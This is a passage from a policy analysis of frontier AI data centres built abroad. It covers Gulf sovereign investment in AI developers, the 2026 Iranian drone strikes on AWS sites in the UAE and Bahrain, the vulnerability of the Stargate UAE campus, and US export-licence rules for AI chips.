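A host government can also gain influence over a developer by buying its shares. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, is the UAE's national security adviser and also controls G42.

In October 2026 MGX was discussing a group of Emirati funds that might put up to $10 billion into OpenAI, which hoped to raise $30 billion in total. OpenAI first sought a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, but by 6 November it had to lower that to $1.25 trillion and was seeking less money. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* relayed reports that the Emirati group would be the largest investor, with several billion dollars, while SoftBank planned to invest only hundreds of millions. A day later, Reuters' *OpenAI gets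 $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed the first $11 billion, with MGX and SoftBank taking part.

At that valuation, even $10 billion buys only about 0.8% of OpenAI, far too little to control it. The influence comes from OpenAI's need for more money later, which gives it a reason not to offend investors it may soon have to ask again, for instance by closing a site in Abu Dhabi or publicly accusing someone there of theft. There is no public sign that MGX has used its stakes this way, though such influence would be hard to see from outside.

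Abu Dhabi is also a customer. OpenAI's November agreements there cover uses from government permits to Mubadala's investments, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a dispute over the data centre, OpenAI would therefore be arguing with people who buy its products and fund its growth.

The shares also give Abu Dhabi a reason for restraint, because anything that hurts OpenAI lowers their value, but the reason is fairly weak. If a power cut reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, a $10 billion stake would lose $1 billion, and MGX's stakes in two competitors might rise in value.

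The US government can review foreign investments through a committee called CFIUS, which can impose conditions or recommend that the president block them. In *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman (2025) argues that Washington should clarify these rules and speed up approvals for Gulf countries as trusted AI allies. That would make it easier for developers to raise money, but it could leave officials less time to ask what an investor who is also the developer's landlord will learn about its plans.

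### Who depends on whom

CSIS describes the relationship between the United States and the Gulf states as "asymmetric interdependence". The United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly, and the Gulf states rely on American technology to diversify their economies, so each side would have a reason to keep the arrangement going. Brookings is more worried that the high cost of moving the data centres would give hosts leverage in a dispute. It adds that the United States might have to take on new security commitments to defend the sites.

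CSIS probably overstates how much the United States needs the Gulf states when it calls them increasingly indispensable to AI's expansion. The largest planned sites are American, and even Soliman, who strongly favours cooperation, expects the Gulf to receive only 5 to 10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. He also considers relying exclusively on foreign partners an unacceptable risk. Brookings' concern about dependency is more convincing for a single developer, which could have a much larger share of its computing capacity in one country than the industry as a whole does.

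For now, the hosts seem to need the US more than it needs them. They rely on American chips, which the US government can withhold, and on American forces for part of their defence. Soliman wrote in December 2025 that China could not yet supply AI chips abroad for sites of several gigawatts, though it might catch up within a few years. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that American control over model access and administrator accounts gives Washington "real veto power". It cites Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, which came with an American board seat and helped push G42 to cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei.

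The same article calls this leverage fragile. A host that feels mistreated can turn to Chinese suppliers. CSIS says these suppliers face few export limits at home and lead in openly available models. Using the veto would also hurt American companies. If Washington stopped deliveries to Abu Dhabi, for example, OpenAI would be left with ageing chips at its site there.

The two governments' threats also take effect at different speeds. A host can cut the power in minutes, but a US ban on new chips may take years to hurt the host, because the chips already installed keep running. This favours the host in a short crisis and Washington in a long one. A developer with enough spare compute elsewhere to get through the first few months can refuse the host's demands and give its own government time to apply pressure.

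## Missile and drone attacks on data centres

A data centre can be attacked in a regional war even if its host government is friendly. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

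### How Amazon's outage became permanent

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which have separate power supplies and are far enough apart that one fire or flood should not affect two of them. Customers who keep copies in several zones can normally carry on when one fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this arrangement failed in the UAE because the drones knocked out two of the three zones at once.

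AWS at first blamed falling "objects" for a fire at one site, and The Stack reported that it took the company nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were responsible. The company's notice of 2 March, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), lists structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. A drone strike near the Bahrain site was enough to damage it. At least 25 cloud services stopped working properly and 34 more ran poorly. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, reported outages in banking and payments.

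MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status log from a database company that runs part of its service on AWS, gives AWS's repair estimate on 2 March as "at least a day". By 30 April the estimate was several months. According to Developing Telecoms, AWS then told customers that it could not reliably support their applications in either country, and suspended billing. An Ars Technica article summarised on daily.dev put the charges waived by then at $150 million.

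Further attacks had made the repairs harder. On 23 March Amazon said drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). According to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*, in early April Iran struck a site at Hamala that houses AWS equipment and belongs to Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecoms company. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire but did not name the company.

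*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that on 15 September AWS gave up on data it cannot recover, which is anything customers stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. Most customers had already moved, using backups or copies in other countries. The Dubai ride-hailing company Careem moved overnight. AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones and will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

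A frontier developer can fairly easily protect itself against data loss by keeping copies of its weights at home, but it can't back up its chips. On the earlier estimate, six months without a working 1 GW site costs about $3 billion, so a single outage as long as Amazon's would cancel out a six-month head start from building abroad. Amazon's sites were ordinary cloud data centres, so an AI site might take more or less time to repair. But Amazon is one of the most experienced operators in the world, so a newer company would probably not have done better.

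### Iran's threat to Stargate UAE

A day before the Hamala strike became public, Iran named 18 companies and said it would attack their operations in the Middle East. The companies included Oracle, NVIDIA and G42, three of the six partners in Stargate UAE. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that Iran's target list had grown to 29 technology facilities, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

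Later in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had attacked it during the war (The Straits Times). It is about 250 km from the Iranian coast, a distance that a propeller-driven drone covers in under an hour and a half and a ballistic missile in a few minutes.

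Air defences that protect the nearby base may also cover the data centre, but missiles that miss the base, or debris from interceptions, could hit the data centre. Mehdi Paryavi, who heads the International Data Center Authority, an industry body, told Computer Weekly that he used to advise against building data centres near military sites. He now thinks the military should keep away from data centres (*Computer Weekly's How geopolitical instability could reshape Gulf datacentre investments and sovereign AI strategies*).

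Paryavi also wants operators to keep the locations of critical sites secret. That may work for a small building, but anyone can find a gigawatt campus in commercial satellite images.

Iran did not carry out the threat. This is only weak evidence that the site is safe, because it was still under construction and a strike would not have interrupted any service. Iran would gain more from hitting the site once it is full of expensive chips and serving the Emirati government.

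### Why a small amount of damage can stop a large site

Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline without destroying the computers, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, because transformers connect to overhead lines and coolers need moving air.

Damage to the cooling system leaves the operator the least time to react. The pipes of a 1 GW site hold at most about 15,000 cubic metres of coolant, as estimated earlier. If the outdoor coolers stopped while the computers kept running, 1 GW of heat would warm the coolant by 10°C in about ten minutes. It would then enter the racks at 55°C, the temperature at which it normally leaves, instead of 45°C. The operator would have to shut down most of the computers before then.

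A destroyed transformer causes a longer stoppage, because a large replacement can take more than a year to arrive. Data centres keep spare equipment, but engineers usually plan for one or two random faults at a time. An attacker can also target the spare, just as the drones in the UAE hit two zones that should not have failed together.

The site also depends on infrastructure outside its fence. Abu Dhabi's power stations need gas, and a site with cooling towers needs desalinated water every day. CSIS notes that drones stopped nearly half of Saudi oil production in 2019 by hitting two processing plants, so attacks on a few well-chosen targets can disable a national energy system. Fibre is vulnerable too. Breaks in four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A cable break would cut off foreign customers, but Emirati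 users could still reach a site in Abu Dhabi over domestic lines.

### Cheap drones and expensive targets

Estimates of the price of an Iranian Shahed attack drone usually range from $20,000 to $50,000. One of the 100 MW buildings at Stargate UAE costs about $3.8 billion, including its computers. A single drone would rarely destroy a whole building, so it is fairer to compare the drone's price with the cost of lost computing time. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, 100 MW rents for about $4.4 million a day. A $50,000 drone that shuts the building for a month would cause a loss of about $130 million, over 2,500 times its price, not counting repairs.

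Shooting drones down can also cost far more than launching them. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, or 80 times as much as the drone. Firing it is still worthwhile if the alternative is a 10% chance of losing $130 million, which is an expected loss of $13 million. Supply is the harder limit, since the manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025. Guns, jamming and small interceptor drones are much cheaper, and using them against drones can save the Patriots for ballistic missiles, which the cheaper weapons can't stop.

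Even if a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, an attack with 20 drones has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 50 drones, which would cost the attacker at most $2.5 million, the chance is 92%. Real defences are less consistent than this, but the risk of some drones getting through is why Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably protect a site against sustained swarms.

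### The UAE's redesign

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first attacks. In September 2026, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the 5 GW campus. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. The first phase of Stargate UAE would continue where it is, with some added protection against air attacks.

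Most of the other measures are still under consideration. The table lists them with their likely benefits and limits, inferred from how such sites work.

| Measure | What it should help against | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading sites across the country | One attack that stops the whole project | Each site, and the fibre between them |
| Building underground, or inside mountains for military data | Drones and smaller missiles that would hit the computers | Coolers, power lines and entrances at the surface |
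| Interceptors and jamming | Small or moderate attacks | Large attacks, and drones that can navigate without outside signals |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Debris and near misses, as in Bahrain | Outdoor equipment |
| Backup power and cooling | The loss of a transformer or cooling plant | Long failures of the grid or fuel supply |

Burying an AI data centre protects it less than burying a command bunker, because a gigawatt of heat still has to reach the outdoor air. The coolers would cover a large area at the surface, although they are cheaper and quicker to replace than the computers below. A diesel generator gets about 4 kWh from a litre of fuel, so backup power for a 1 GW load would burn some 6 million litres a day, or about 200 tanker lorries. Diesel could keep the site running during a short repair, but could hardly do so through months of war.

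G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details against security standards. Both accounts can be true, because the first phase is going ahead and the revisions mostly concern later phases. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reported that the UAE is also considering putting parts of Dubai's new airport underground for similar protection.

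### What dispersal does to training

If the UAE split 5 GW into ten sites of 500 MW, a strike that disabled one of them would remove 10% of the capacity instead of all of it. Splitting the capacity has little downside for inference, because customers' requests are independent and any site can answer them, but training one model across all ten sites is harder.

In the usual training method, groups of chips work on different data, then combine their proposed changes to the weights before the next step. For a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes, the changes are about as large, so two sites would each have to send the other about 16 trillion bits per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, the exchange would add 16 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second (Tbit/s), and the chips would be idle for much of that time. Cutting the exchange to 2 seconds would require 8 Tbit/s in each direction.

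Spreading frontier training across several sites in the UAE makes it more expensive and complicated, but does not rule it out. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry over 20 Tbit/s, and the country is small enough that signals would cross it in a few milliseconds. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft linked AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fibre in 2025. Developers can also cut the traffic between sites several hundredfold by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before merging the results, though it is less clear how well this works for the largest models.

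If a training run were spread across several sites and a strike disabled one, the others could resume it from the last saved copy at about 90% of the original speed. A strike might stop a run housed on a single campus altogether.

A more serious problem with dispersal is that it makes theft harder to prevent. A cap on outgoing data can slow a thief down for weeks, but an 8 Tbit/s link between sites could carry the full weights out of a building in two seconds. The developer would have to encrypt the links and protect all ten sites as one network, whose cables would run for hundreds of kilometres through the host's territory.

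Spreading a campus across distant sites also makes air defence more expensive. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion. One battery would add about 0.5% to the cost of a single 5 GW campus, which is about $190 billion, while ten batteries for ten distant sites would add about 5%. The country would need ten trained crews, and cities and military bases would need the same batteries. Officials could put the sites closer together to share defences, but they would lose some of the benefit of spreading them out.

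### Who pays for the defence

Nobody has said publicly who will pay to defend Stargate UAE. Standard property insurance excludes war, and Paryavi expects investors to demand a premium for building in the region. At Epoch AI's cost estimate, each percentage point of yearly risk of losing the 1 GW cluster adds about $380 million a year in expected losses. That is more than the $350 million that cheap power saved in the earlier example.

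So far Gulf governments have paid for much of the defence through their armed forces. According to the research institute MEPEI, their air defences intercepted about three times as many missiles and drones as Iran aimed at Israel over the same period, and gave data centres the same protection as energy sites. If this continues, the host government is in effect subsidising the developer. American taxpayers would pay if American forces defended the site, even though the company chose it partly because it was quicker to build there.

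The United States has no public treaty obliging it to defend the UAE, whereas an armed attack on Narvik would fall under NATO's mutual defence clause. Semafor reported before the war that Qatar had a non-binding American security guarantee and that Saudi Arabia had signed a strategic defence agreement in 2025. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that AI was "the mother of all insurance policies" for Gulf rulers, because Washington would want to protect what American companies had built there.

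The war did not really test this idea, because American forces were already in the Gulf to protect bases, oil and shipping, and would have fought there without any data centres. Washington has since rewarded the UAE's wartime role with easier access to chips, which will put more American technology within Iran's range. CSIS expects compute to bind the United States to the Gulf more tightly than Washington admits in its official strategy. That seems right even without a treaty. A president who had encouraged American companies to build in Abu Dhabi would, as the UAE knows, find it very hard to ignore an attack on them.

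A commitment that grows in this way is worse than an explicit one in some respects. Congress does not vote on it, Iran may misjudge it, and the developer has little reason to consider the cost of defending a site when choosing one. The US government could instead state in advance which sites it would help defend and charge the companies or the host country for that defence.

### Investors and developers since the war

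The attacks do not seem to have driven the largest investors away. MEPEI reports that a week after the first strikes, the Canadian asset manager Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the UAE government said its investment priorities had not changed. In May, Soliman (2026) argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that the media had been wrong to declare the Gulf's AI ambitions over.

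Amazon's own behaviour is more informative, since it suffered the damage. At the end of August it said its first Saudi cloud region would open in December 2026 and it would provide up to 50 MW with Humain by 2028 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026)). At $30 billion per gigawatt, 50 MW costs about $1.5 billion, which is less than 1% of the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone (Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026)). The Saudi plans show that Amazon still wants Gulf customers, but not that it would put a large share of its AI capacity there.

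Most of these announcements also come from governments and companies that were already committed. Sovereign funds can wait decades for a return and have political reasons to keep building. Commercial lenders can't wait as long and don't have those political reasons, so the interest rates they now charge for Gulf data centres would be better evidence of how much effect the war has had.

### Attacks on sites at home

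American data centres are also vulnerable. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, in which rival countries try to weaken each other's AI capacity. They can do this by hacking a site's cooling or power controls, and such an attack is harder to trace than a missile strike. The model maps possible attacks but does not estimate how likely they are.

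Physical sabotage has happened in the United States too. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and repairs took almost a month. In 2022 gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. A Texas man received a ten-year sentence in 2021 for plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Norway also has problems with sabotage of cables and energy systems.

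Distance does not completely protect a site from drones either. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and used them against air bases, one of them over 4,000 km from Ukraine. A hostile state could try the same in Texas. But Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing that operation, and it would be hard to repeat once the defenders knew the method. Iran, by contrast, can keep launching drones at Abu Dhabi from its own territory for as long as its stocks last.

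## Export licences and the security conditions attached to them

The US government can decide who receives American-designed chips, even for data centres in places where it has no authority over the land, such as Abu Dhabi or Narvik. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export licensing. It can refuse a shipment, or allow it on condition that the buyer guards the chips and screens its customers. In July 2026 BIS gave up much of this power over the largest buyers in the UAE. Four months later it tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

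### How an American rule reaches a foreign data centre

Whether a chip needs an export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and where the user's parent company has its headquarters.

BIS classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The controls also cover chips made in other countries if the chips have a close enough link to the United States, according to the law firm Covington. This matters because a Taiwanese company makes most of NVIDIA's best chips. The controls continue after delivery, so a buyer in Dubai may need American permission to pass its chips to another company there.

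BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Iran. Group D:4 is for countries that raise missile concerns. It includes Saudi Arabia and, until July, included the UAE. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Norway.

The headquarters test, which dates from November 2023, stops a Chinese company from getting around the destination rules by buying through a subsidiary in a country such as Norway. Exporters later had reason to doubt whether the test still applied, because the Trump administration had stopped enforcing a newer rule that overlapped with it. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

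These tests worked poorly against renting. A Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia over the internet without buying or importing any.

### From site standards to a worldwide cap

In October 2024 BIS created a way for data centres to qualify in advance to receive chips. An operator that met strict physical security and cybersecurity standards could receive them under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The programme excluded countries under an arms embargo (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

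In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, and to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Buyers in 18 favoured places could have avoided the chip licence by certifying that they met certain conditions. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* lists Norway among these places but not Portugal, so Nscale's campus at Sines, in Portugal, might have had to compete for a share of a national quota.

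Large cloud companies could earn wider permission, but they could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the favoured countries, according to the copy of the regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile. They could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. These caps would have limited the dependency on host states described earlier. In the example of a developer with 100 units of compute, losing 25 would cut its research from 40 units to 15, but it could still serve every customer.

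However, the caps counted chips by owner. When several companies shared a data centre, the Bureau of Industry and Security told the owner of the chips to apply for permission. OpenAI rents virtually all its compute, so the caps would have applied to Oracle or Microsoft instead. By renting from several such companies, OpenAI could have gone over 25% without any of them doing so.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to comply and in the same week that it unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. BIS stopped enforcing the rule at once but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed the special export category for model weights. The remaining licences therefore mainly control the chips at a foreign site,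 not the weights.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, moved the UAE from group D:4 to group A:5. This makes it easier to send the country military equipment, satellites and technology for oil and nuclear power. BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran in the 2026 war, its trade with the United States and its own export controls.

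For AI chips the new group changes less than it seems to, because BIS kept a licence requirement for the UAE. A shipment escapes it only if the final recipient and every end user are approved entities:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

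Approved entities can import as many chips as they like. In November 2025, G42 received permission to import the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, which would not have filled even the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Now G42, OpenAI or Oracle could fill the whole campus without seeking further permission. Anthropic is not on the approved list, and it is unclear whether it could use Amazon's chips in the UAE, because that depends on whether BIS treats a company that rents chips as an end user.

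Other companies can ask to join. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require the Secretary to consult the Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export licences. BIS will consider a company's "compliance capabilities and track record", among other things. The rule sets no standard for how an approved entity must guard its buildings, vet its technicians or limit outgoing data, whereas the 2024 programme made site security a condition of entry.

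MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund, still needs licences. BIS states in the rule that it intends to "favorably review" applications that involve MGX, but gives no reason for singling out the company.

BIS expected the rule to save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. Buyers gain more from no longer risking a refusal or a long wait, which could cost a large site billions of dollars. Companies on the approved list will also have to report fewer of their investments in American businesses to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

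### Could G42 become an American company?

G42 and Core42 had 270 days from the start of the rule to "become U.S. companies". If they failed, they would have to apply for approval like anyone else. The rule does not define a US company, so it is unclear whether G42 would need a new headquarters, an American majority owner or both.

In July Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. Later talks covered two options, a majority stake and a new company in the United States, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment.

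A sale would give American courts and regulators more power over G42's managers and records, but it might change much less inside the data centre. An American fund could buy 51% of the shares and keep the same managers and technicians. Protecting weights depends more on who can enter the building and who controls the machines than on who owns the company.

American ownership would not make access permanent, although The Next Web argues that it is attractive because it would never need renewal. BIS issued the July rule without public consultation, and it could remove names from the list in the same way. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government announced a worldwide cap, dropped it, lifted licence requirements for the UAE's biggest buyers and imposed them on five more countries. A lender to a ten-year project would have good reason to charge more because of that uncertainty.

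The deadline also gives G42 a reason to import quickly. After 6 April it might need permission to import more chips, but those already in Abu Dhabi would keep running.

### Norway, the UAE and Saudi Arabia compared

Norway is the simplest case, because Microsoft can fill the Narvik data centre with Vera Rubin chips without a licence. BIS did not enforce the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement for Norway before the rule was repealed in November. The repeal returned the general requirement to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, none of which includes Norway.

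Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4, where even American companies need a licence to send advanced chips. Amazon can send them to its own data centres in the UAE without a licence but must apply for one to send them to its new Saudi region. In November 2025, on the same day as G42's approval, the Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. It required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions but did not publish the details. At about 2 kW per chip, Humain's allowance would use 70 MW, or under 4% of the 1.9 GW it wants by 2030. Humain's October 2026 agreement with NVIDIA alone covers up to 84 MW. To reach its target, Humain will need many more licences, and BIS can review its conduct each time it applies.

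| | Norway | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced AI chips | Not normally | Yes, except for approved entities | Yes |
| Who can buy without one | Almost any company without a Chinese parent | Government agencies, G42 and Core42 until April 2027, eight US companies | Nobody |
| Limit on quantity | None | None for approved entities | Set by each licence, such as 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
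| When BIS can add security conditions | Only in unusual cases that need a licence | When it admits a new entity or licenses another buyer | With every licence |

The ranking of countries by ease of access does not match the risks very well. Norway's independent courts and its alliance with the United States justify lighter treatment. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia differ little in law and government, and both are within range of Iranian missiles. The UAE gets easier access mainly because of what it has done for Washington, which is a reason to reward it but little evidence of how well its technicians protect servers.

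### What a licence condition can check

Licence conditions can be detailed. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set terms for selling some advanced chips to China. It required an independent laboratory to test every shipment, the buyer to screen its customers, and the applicant to list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS could in principle set similar terms for a data centre in Riyadh.

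An inspector can check whether the chips are still there. A site with 100,000 GB300s has about 1,400 racks. Suppose its owner has secretly sold 28 of them. An inspector who picks 100 racks at random from the delivery records and checks their serial numbers on site has about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing. Each rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so it is much harder to smuggle than loose chips. But BIS has few inspectors abroad, and the host government has to let them in.

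A chip can also help prove its own location. A trusted server nearby sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Given the speed of signals in fibre, a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 km away. If someone moved the chip from Abu Dhabi to Beijing, about 6,000 km away, its reply to a server in Abu Dhabi would take at least 60 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the key. NVIDIA developed optional location software in 2025, but the July rule does not require approved entities to use it.

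Inspections and location checks do not reveal who is using the chips. A rack in Abu Dhabi used all day by a company in Shanghai would pass both. The operator has to know who its customers are and who owns them, because a Chinese developer could rent through a newly formed company in a third country.

G42 has agreed to monitoring as well as customer screening. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that the company would build an "unprecedented" monitoring system to American specifications, The Next Web reports. The system should let US officials confirm that nobody is using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. Its reliability depends on where the readings come from. A dishonest administrator might be able to alter readings from G42's own management software, while signed reports from the chips themselves would be harder to fake.

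### The November rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, directly addresses the renting of compute. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the data centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

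The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or roughly 200 to 300 GB300s, which fill three to four racks. On the assumptions used earlier for Stargate UAE, 760 H100s would need over six years for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. A Chinese company could still rent just under the threshold at many separate sites, but BIS counts linked data centres together, and sites without fast links are of little use for one large training run. The rule should therefore restrict training more than inference, which a company can easily divide between sites.

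The rule could also apply in Norway, where Nscale is reportedly developing a site at Glomfjord for ByteDance. If this unconfirmed report is correct, Nscale's suppliers may need a licence to send chips there. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok's users. To use the exemption, an operator would have to show that ByteDance used the chips to recommend videos and not to train a chatbot, which is difficult because the same chips can do both.

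BIS also introduced licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. The July rule does not require monthly reports for American companies in the UAE, although they would be an easy way to track the chips there.

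### What remains without licences

Under BIS's July rule, approved entities that no longer need a licence must still obey restrictions on particular uses and users. One of these is the November rule on Chinese customers, so G42 cannot freely rent a large cluster to a Chinese developer. Suppliers must keep records, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. BIS can also remove a company from the approved list or, under the November policy, downgrade a country that tolerates evasion.

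These powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong. When a licence is required, the buyer has to satisfy officials before the chips arrive, and officials can delay a doubtful case. Otherwise, they first have to discover a violation, by which time the chips are already installed. Existing conditions on G42's first 35,000 chips should remain in force, but they would not automatically cover chips that it buys without a licence.

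Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, says that the July change will strengthen AI security and that some commentary on it was inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has a reasonable case on security where the buyer is American. Washington can regulate OpenAI and Oracle at home, and easier exports may let them own machines that they would otherwise rent from G42. The case is weaker for G42, because the US government has given up its best opportunity to inspect a foreign owner's security before each large purchase.

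### What the UAE gave in return

The UAE made concessions to obtain this access. G42 removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg that the company had sold all its Chinese investments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. In May 2025 the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and prevent diversion. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

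In return, the partnership allowed for up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's latest chips a year, enough for about 1 GW of GB300s. Matching a 5 GW campus with equal capacity in America would cost the UAE about $150 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt, or 11% of the $1.4 trillion it has pledged to invest there. If it keeps that pledge, the campus will not simply move capacity out of the United States. But Abu Dhabi would have a stake in the American sites, and American builders would still have to find power for them.

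Outsiders cannot easily verify G42's break with China. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Selling shares and removing equipment are visible steps, but they do not show whether individual employees still have contacts in China.

### The diversion record

Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, partly by mislabelling them. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. It reportedly made $12 billion in deals for NVIDIA chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

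Neither case involved Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. Chips are probably harder to steal from a closely watched campus with a few well-known tenants than from an ordinary warehouse. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, that case is more relevant to G42 and Humain, because it suggests that a large customer that deals directly with NVIDIA could hide where its chips end up or who uses them.

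### Critics, and the threat of Chinese suppliers

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, attacked the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. Her criticism centres on MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the fund paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family.

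A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee states that people and companies linked to the UAE, with the backing of its national security adviser, invested $500 million in World Liberty for almost half of the company four days before Trump's inauguration. It counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. Helberg rejected the suggestion of a trade and told Congress that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct.

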